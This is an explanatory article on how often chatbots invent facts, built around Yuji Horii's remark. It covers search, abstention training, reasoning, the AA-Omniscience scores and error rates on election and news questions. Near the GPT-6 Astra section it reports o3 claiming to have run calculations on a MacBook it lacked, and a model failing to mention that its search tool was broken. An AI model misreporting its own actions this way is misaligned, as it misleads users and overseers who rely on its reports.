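Kazei found that changing the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B could make most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but the model went on to refuse in only about a third of these and went back to answering in the rest. Forcing it to start with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well. The opposite change turned most of its refusals into made-up answers and left its correct answers intact. In this model, at least, whether it attempts an answer is partly separate from whether it has the fact.

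That decision also varies greatly between models. When *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models' knowledge of individual people, some models often declined to describe people they didn't recognise, while others always wrote a confident biography. On the same day, one chatbot might have told Horii that he worked for Nintendo and another that it had no reliable information about him.

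## What makes newer chatbots invent less

Developers have changed chatbots in at least four ways that can make an answer like "Nintendo" rarer, though none works every time. They have let models search the web, trained them to decline to answer when unsure, built models that store more facts, and had models reason before answering.

### Looking up the answer

Web search is a form of grounding. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Who does Yuji Horii work for?" The model can answer immediately or write a search query, such as "Yuji Horii company". The chatbot's software sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. Each result usually has a title, a web address and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. The model can then answer, search again or request the full text of a page. If the added text includes the fact that Horii runs his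 own company, Armor Project, the right answer becomes a likely continuation, even if the model would otherwise be more likely to answer "Nintendo".

Several researchers have tested the same models with and without search. In *Look It Up* (2025, since revised with tests from August 2026), Kale used 783 questions about fixed facts that the models could have learned in training. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues used harder questions whose answers change over time. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training and asked the models whether statements giving the old or the new version were accurate.

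| Model | Test | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Kale, fixed facts | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Kale, fixed facts | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hu and colleagues, changing facts | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hu and colleagues, changing facts | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Hu and colleagues, changing facts | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Walters and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 55.7% | 97.5% |

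The figures for Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, leave out abstentions. Random guessing would get about half of those claims right. Search helped every model in the table, but it helped Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, only a little.

Search also helps with longer answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, held conversations with chatbots about law, research, medicine and programming, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. A second model then looked up the sources and judged whether they supported the claims. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed this check 60.0% of the time, and with search 30.2%. (For programming, the researchers counted whole answers with an invented package or function instead of single claims, and there search didn't help Opus at all.)

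### How search goes wrong

A chatbot with a search tool may not use it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions they wrote from news articles published after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the questions, but Mistral Small searched on only 20%. On most of the others, it chose "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

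GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also searched more often when the question contained a year or a word like "recent". They searched 98–99% of the time with such a cue, but without one GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. "Who does Yuji Horii work for?" has no such cue, so a model might well answer it from memory. The study can't show how often Gemini searched, because its program recorded a search for every Gemini answer, whether or not Gemini had searched.

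A model that searches can still write a poor query or find a poor page. Kale also asked 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, many about who holds a particular job. No model got more than 71.4% right, even with search. In a sample of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures after searching, 44% came from a bad query, 40% from outdated or inadequate sources, and 16% from misusing good evidence. When Kale bypassed the built-in search and gave each model a summary of Google's top two results, GPT-5's score rose from 71.4% to 90.9%. The two set-ups used different search systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better queries.

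Hu and colleagues found that the models' main difficulty came after they had retrieved the right page. They took questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had got wrong and gave the models only the pages with the answer. If a model then succeeded, the researchers put the other pages back. The model often failed again, which showed that the conflicting pages had misled it. This seems to contradict Kale's result, but the questions from Hu and colleagues needed more reasoning, and the two studies sort mistakes differently. If a search returns both an old page and a current one and the model relies on the old one, Kale could attribute the mistake to the source, while Hu and colleagues would call it distraction.

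In the closest published parallel to Horii's question, Walters and colleagues asked Luna on 8 August 2026 whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. Luna searched once, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches. In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This comparison alone doesn't prove that reading the page prevents mistakes, because models may open pages for different kinds of questions. A second experiment gives better evidence: Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page itself, but none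 when the researchers gave it the page.

Some models still misread a page they have been given. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even when given the right page. Walters and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured the old and new clubs at each layer of its computation. When it failed, it often came to favour the new club, then switched to the old one in the last few layers. If Horii's chatbot strongly associated him with Nintendo, it might likewise stick with Nintendo despite being given a correct page.

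A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test and described the test's questions as time-sensitive, although the paper stresses that the answers shouldn't change over time. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search got the reference itself wrong for 6.4% of claims, but for 51.6% the source did not support the claim. This is partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found.

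Search can also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves answers to answerable questions but makes models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Kale found that when the models had search, they gave more correct answers but also overstated how sure they were.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Ordinary right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, so developers can try rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" during training. In reward training, the model answers the same question several times, a program scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In preference training, developers show the model pairs of responses in which "I don't know" is the better one.

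*KARL* (2026) reports that explicitly rewarding abstention reduces hallucinations but also makes models refuse questions they could have answered. A fixed reward can be too large for easy questions and too small for hard ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model got wrong more often before this training. The method also lowers the reward if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

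In experiments from October 2026, Terven and colleagues showed how large the drawback can be. They tested reward training and what they call a selector, a separate component that decides whether to release an answer, at required confidence levels of 65% and 85%.

To build the selector, the researchers collected 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions and marked each one right or wrong. They trained a modified copy of the model to predict the mark from the question and answer alone, then used 500 other questions to turn its ratings into realistic probabilities that an answer was right. In use, the original model wrote an answer, and the system showed it only if that probability was above the required level.

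Their published percentages imply these results for every 100 questions in the main trivia test, averaged over the two levels:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reward-trained version with the best score | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Original model with a simple confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Original model with the trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

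The selector gave about 30 fewer wrong answers than the original model, but also about 19 fewer right ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not in a pub quiz, where wrong answers usually carry no penalty.

The table probably shows too many wrong answers, because the automatic marking accepted only listed wordings. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that the program had marked wrong. They did not pick these responses at random, so the true error rate remains unknown. However, correcting the marks barely changed the selector's advantage on this test.

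A technical problem with reward training may also have contributed to its uneven results. The method compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same question. If the model attempts an answer every time, requiring more confidence lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. A model that never abstains therefore gets no direct signal that it should. Terven and colleagues noted this problem but did not test whether it caused their results.

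The selector showed answers to only 9.5% of a second set of questions, and 43.0% of those answers were wrong according to the automatic marking. It would have scored better by never answering. A developer who uses trivia to tune when a chatbot declines to answer can't assume that the tuning will work for questions about medicine or game designers.

### Storing more facts

A model can invent less by learning more, even if it guesses just as often when it hasn't learned the answer. The share of all questions it gets wrong is roughly the share whose answers it hasn't learned multiplied by how often it guesses on those questions.

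Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured accuracy and hallucination separately on 6,000 difficult closed-book questions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all the questions (0.61 × 0.81). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all the questions, less than half GPT-5's share.

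If a future model knew 70% of the answers and guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would be wrong on about 24% of the questions. Its users would notice a big improvement, even though it would guess just as often when it didn't know the answer. But someone who mostly asked about obscure subjects would still get plenty of invented answers.

Larger models tend to invent less. In Fan and colleagues' test conversations without search, the average failure rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Greater knowledge is a plausible reason, but larger models may also follow instructions better, so these figures don't isolate the effect of knowledge.

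In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, training on more text could lead a model to guess about some people it would otherwise have declined to discuss, because it would now know a little about them.

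Horii is well documented, so a newer model could simply have learned the right answer about him. Asking who employs him would then be a poor test of how the same model answers questions about a lesser-known designer.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct a bad start. Asked who employs Horii, a model might first write "Nintendo", then write that Enix published the first Dragon Quest, and then add that Horii has his own company. The benefit is easy to understand in mathematics, where a model can check each step. It is less obvious why reasoning should help with a question about someone's employer, because the answer has to be remembered rather than calculated.

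In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B on closed-book questions with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's stored knowledge stayed the same. All three did better with reasoning, even though most of the questions were simple.

The researchers identified two reasons why reasoning improves accuracy. One is the extra computation itself. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated many times, it answered 26.2% of 1,000 short factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with real reasoning. The other is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the right one when its reasoning listed the kings in order.

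Reasoning can also go wrong, because the model may invent the related facts. When every fact that Gekhman and colleagues could check in the reasoning was true, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time. When at least one was false, it was right 26.4% of the time. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

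Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce unsupported claims. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues found such claims in 46.4% of cases for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate was almost the same at all three levels of effort. More reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more claims, and so more chances for error.

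Training a model to reason may even teach it false facts. Developers often reward only the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) give the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and finishes with the right answer. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false statement.

They tracked such statements in six open models during training and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose a false fact they had written in a rewarded response, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training. Whether the model had retracted the fact made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on those facts. The effect is modest, and picking a false option from a list isn't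 the same as volunteering it in conversation. But it suggests that a training method that works well for mathematics may make models less reliable on factual questions.

Surveys disagree about the overall effect of reasoning on hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that this is disputed for fully trained models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a specific change improved reasoning while making a model less factual. Comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences. Gekhman and colleagues avoided that problem by testing models with reasoning on and off. The models answered more questions correctly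 with it on, at least when the answers were short. However, the tests count correct answers, so they don't show whether a model guesses or abstains on the questions it still can't answer.

### Which change Horii could have noticed

A newer chatbot might have avoided the Nintendo answer by finding Horii's company on the web, declining to name an employer, learning the right one in training, or correcting itself before replying. Abstention by itself fits his remark least well, because he also called AI "really smart". The other three would look much the same to him, as correct answers, unless he noticed links to web pages or the model's displayed reasoning.

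Horii's remark doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, because he didn't say which chatbots he was comparing or whether they could search. To separate the causes, someone would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and with reasoning on and off, and count how often it answered wrongly and how often it declined to answer. Horii may also have switched to a better product or started asking easier questions.

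## How invention is measured, and the scores in 2026

To measure how often a chatbot makes things up, researchers need questions with known answers and a way to separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. AA-Omniscience, the test behind the figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku above, has both. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The company has kept adding new models since November 2025, so it has results from before and after Horii's remark.

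### The questions and the marking

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program using GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the final version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025, so out-of-date training can't explain most of the mistakes.

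All the questions are closed-book. The model is instructed to give only the answer, or to make it clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model that guesses is therefore not following its instructions.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. Gemini marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, Gemini marks the response as not attempted.

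The marking can be strict. In one example from the marker's instructions, "1.5" counts as incorrect because the software's full version number is 1.5.0. Few people would call that making things up, so some of the answers marked wrong are probably not what Horii had in mind.

The questions are also deliberately difficult. Jackson and colleagues tried them on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set challenging. Any model will make more mistakes on them than on the questions most people ask a chatbot, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a chatbot misleads its users.

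### What a hallucination rate of 70% means

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from the marks. If c is the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, they are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often the model answers when it should have abstained. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

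Here is an invented example, in which two models answer the same 100 questions and neither gives any partly correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 21 | 2 |
| Declined | 9 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% | 2 ÷ 50 = 4% |
| Net score | 70 − 21 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 21 ÷ 91 = 23% | 2 ÷ 52 = 4% |

Model A's hallucination rate is 70%, but only 23% of the answers it gives are false. The 70% applies to the 30 questions it couldn't answer correctly. (For Model B the two percentages are almost the same, but only because it happens to decline about as many questions as it gets right.)

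The net scores are nearly equal, but the models would seem very different to someone using them. Model A makes ten times as many false statements as Model B, which declines almost half the questions and would soon become annoying. Model A better fits Horii's description of AI as "really smart", while Model B better fits his claim that it "hardly ever makes things up".

A program that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which in November 2025 would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

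### From 2025 to the latest scores

At the launch in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. The other 33 did no better than the program that declines everything. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with just 4.8.

Scores rose quickly after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in the results Jackson and colleagues had published by 24 April 2026. By 5 September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in a later version of their results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 67.

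The company doesn't give the number of wrong answers in its summaries, but it equals the accuracy minus the net score. In the table below, the numbers of wrong answers, GPT-5's net score and the last three hallucination rates were calculated from other published figures.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
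| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | about 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | late 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The words in brackets are the settings for how much the model reasons. The published figures are rounded, so Fable 5.2's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Its entry includes a "fallback", presumably a second model that takes over when Fable's safeguards block a question.

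GPT-5.5 makes up fewer answers than GPT-5 simply because it can answer more questions correctly. Wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per hundred questions, even though the hallucination rate rose slightly, from 81% to about 86%.

The last row of the table isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The new edition has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new edition, so an easier test can't explain Fable 5.2's lead. But the gap between 43 and 67 doesn't measure exactly how much better Fable 5.2 is than Fable 5.1.

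Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates in version 1.1, at 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2.

The two Geminis must also have left a lot of questions unanswered. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. They gave so few wrong answers that an accuracy much above 65% would have put them in the top three, so they must have declined or given a partly correct answer to at least about a third of the questions. Fable 5.2 resembles Model A in the invented example, and the two Geminis may well resemble Model B.

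A low rate is impressive only if the model also has some knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in version 1.1, at 8%. In September the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Models of that size can't store many facts, so they presumably got these rates by declining to answer almost everything.

High general ability doesn't guarantee a low rate of invention either. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on tests of overall intelligence could still do badly on AA-Omniscience. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the leading models on most other tests but had a better net score than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. Horii's impression that AI is smart is therefore weak evidence that it rarely invents facts.

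### Which models Horii could have been using

The Gemini 4 scores probably came too late to explain Horii's experience. His remarks appeared in English on 25 August 2026, and the Famitsu interview may date from 9 August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model on 3 September, used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the Google model in its comparison tables. Artificial Analysis had apparently not tested a Gemini 4 model by 5 September. The three lowest hallucination rates in its AA-Omniscience results that day were 1%, 12% and 13%, and a Gemini 4 model with a rate near 4% would have ranked second.

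In August, the public could probably use Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been on the leaderboard since at least April, and perhaps Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 5 September, neither was in the top three on any measure, so their net scores were no higher than 43.

In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33, but it was not among the top three for accuracy (56% or more) or for hallucination rate (25% or less). It must therefore have got between about 46% and 56% of the questions right and between 13% and 24% wrong. Of the answers it gave, somewhere between a fifth and a third were false.

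Chatty Slimey may not have used that model. Players can talk to it aloud, and companies often use lighter models for live speech because they respond faster. A lighter model would probably have less factual knowledge.

Horii had also praised ChatGPT. Astra came out too late for his remark to refer to it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, isn't in the published top-three lists. The closest available figures are GPT-5.5's from April: 57% right and 37% wrong. If those figures are any guide, someone who asked ChatGPT difficult professional questions in the summer of 2026, with web search off, would have thought Horii badly mistaken.

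Hardly anyone uses ChatGPT like that. Horii could presumably let it search. He also asked it for advice, and giving advice is far easier than recalling a heating value to one decimal place. If he meant that the models of August 2026 had more or less stopped inventing facts, the test scores show he was wrong. He could still be right if he meant only that an ordinary person would rarely catch them doing it.

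### Questions about people

AA-Omniscience is a poor match for the question Horii remembers asking, which was about who employs a game designer. It covers topics that matter to professions and industries, and Jackson and colleagues avoided trivia.

PersonQA, one of OpenAI's own tests, comes much closer to measuring invention. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures a model's accuracy on the answers it attempts. In 2025 the company published hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the newer but smaller o4-mini, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. OpenAI suggested that o4-mini did badly partly because smaller models have "less world knowledge", according to Futurism.

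These percentages aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. From OpenAI's description, its rate appears to be the share of attempted answers that are wrong, though it could be the share of all questions answered wrongly. Either way, Model A from the invented example would score between 21% and 23%, while Artificial Analysis would give the same answers a rate of 70%.

The results make Horii's anecdote easy to believe. As recently as 2025, one of OpenAI's newest models was wrong about people nearly half the time on a test of this kind. But the improvement he noticed wasn't steady. Someone who switched from o1 to o3 that year and asked about people could reasonably have said that AI was making more things up.

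PersonQA is now mainly of historical interest. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes a different test. OpenAI collected real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and had newer models respond to them. It then checked whether each new response contained any error, and whether it repeated the one the user had reported.

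This test nearly repeats Horii's experience, but with a newer model. If the Nintendo answer came from ChatGPT and he had flagged it, his question could have been used in a test like this. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, with the biggest improvement when the models had little time to reason.

OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates for ordinary use. The test uses conversations in which earlier models went wrong, so they are unusually hard, and it leaves out every error that users failed to notice. The test is decent evidence that newer versions of ChatGPT invent less than older ones, at least where users had already noticed an older version's errors. It can't show that ChatGPT now "hardly ever" makes things up.

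### English and Japanese

Horii presumably talks to chatbots in Japanese, but all the questions in the original AA-Omniscience are in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other languages and cultures.

Artificial Analysis tests models in Japanese, but not for hallucination. It uses Global-MMLU-Lite, which has about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. The model chooses one of four options, and abstaining earns nothing, as in most tests. The results can show that a model knows less in Japanese than in English, but not whether it abstains more often as a result or gives more wrong answers.

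The English scores could make a model look more or less accurate than it is for a Japanese user, because the language a model does better in may depend on the subject. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original questions, so someone could translate them into Japanese, put both versions to the same model and compare the number of wrong answers. Repeating the test with questions about Japanese subjects would show whether the language of the question matters less when most of the sources are Japanese.

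### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Nine days after Horii's remarks appeared in English, OpenAI published a figure, later changed, that seemed to support him. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September gave the model 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI had published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrawn it and republished it later that afternoon. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. In the copy from 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and Sol's had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI had restored both original figures by the following evening, and they were still in a copy from 10 September.

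An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run. The spokesperson also said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why this figure halved and then doubled again.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on such tests at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that numbers changed in the last hours before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed when they revise a result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions, and that doing so is good for marketing. They also complained that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

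If the test had 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 failures and 2% would be 10, a difference that could plausibly arise from running the test again. With 10,000 items, it would be 420 failures against 200, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Artificial Analysis does publish the size of its test. With 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

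The test probably measured how often the models misrepresented their own capabilities, rather than how often they got facts wrong in the usual sense. OpenAI lists it without a definition in a table on alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. But the text of the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. This is most likely the same test, since the table's 12.2% is 2.9 times its 4.2%.

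In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research group, found that o3 would claim to have run calculations on an external MacBook Pro, which it didn't have, and copied the results into ChatGPT, as Futurism reported. In a related test in the system card, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool wasn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

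Claims like these are hallucinations too, and relying on them could harm a user. But a model that never made them could still produce the false statement that Yuji Horii works for Nintendo. The Next Web (2026) reported simply that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, which a reader could easily take to mean that ChatGPT now gets about one fact in 24 wrong.

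## Errors found in news, election, legal and coding answers

Other researchers have tested chatbots on questions about elections, the news, programming and the law, which are closer to everyday use than those in AA-Omniscience. The error rates they found range from zero to nearly 90%, partly because the researchers counted different kinds of error.

Horii's claim is about invention, but few of the published error figures measure invention alone. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for a registration deadline. If it gives a date no state ever set, it has made something up. If it gives the deadline from the previous election, the answer is outdated. It might also give the right date but cite a page that doesn't mention it, or leave out that late voters can still register in person. Any of these errors could mislead the voter.

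### Elections

The day before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI products, and the article's figures came from that test.

The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, in the same words, to ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini and two AI features of Google Search. They had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by the time the nonprofit's founder announced the results (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

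In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as when and how to vote, were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, so most of the faulty answers probably would not have misled voters in this way.

Error rates varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. So a Claude user and a ChatGPT user could honestly disagree about how reliable AI is.

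Anthropic replied that the researchers had accessed Claude partly through an API, which lets other programs use the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. These replies are from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

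Gardner's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the differences between products may be less precise than they look. It also groups inaccurate and outdated facts together. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Claude could have made them up or taken them from an old page.

The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in three states. The Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The test didn't cover Japanese.

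An earlier study, *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, another American nonprofit, found a large improvement. Researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature common voter questions and checked the factual claims against official state sources. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers and 6.9% of 216 Google answers contained an error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers.

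The improvement is a little less impressive than it sounds. The second round covered three states instead of six. From about 2 February, Google also replaced many of its written summaries of election topics with plain lists of links, which make few claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement is more convincing. But when the researchers asked who was running for governor, its list of candidates was incomplete 88.9% of the time. The problem was worst in Arizona, where candidates were still entering the race.

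ChatGPT had no recorded errors in early 2026, but one in ten of its answers was wrong in October. This doesn't mean it had got worse, because the October test covered many more places and used different questions. OpenAI had promised in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to show voting information from a partner, Democracy Works, in ChatGPT from the autumn. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT was already using that information in the October test.

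Other election tests have produced higher figures, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models made more things up. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) was probably citing that study when it reported a week later that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer can still be entirely true.

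*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the highest figure. In a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. That is the worst rate, not the average, and a guide covers many facts, so it has more chances to contain a mistake than a short answer does.

Chatbots can also repeat what a person has made up. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Its figures had appeared in AI answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). They had also fooled The New York Times and other organisations that collect polls. A chatbot that accurately quotes a fake poll misleads the user without inventing anything.

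### News

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the chatbots about the news and judged the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, found in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

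Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Most of these were sourcing problems, which were significant in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other products. The 76% is therefore not the share of answers in which Gemini made things up. Even the 20% for accuracy includes outdated facts, such as answers that named Francis as the current pope after his death. The broadcasters collected their answers in mid-2025, well before Square Enix announced Chatty Slimey.

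Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, published a more recent test in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

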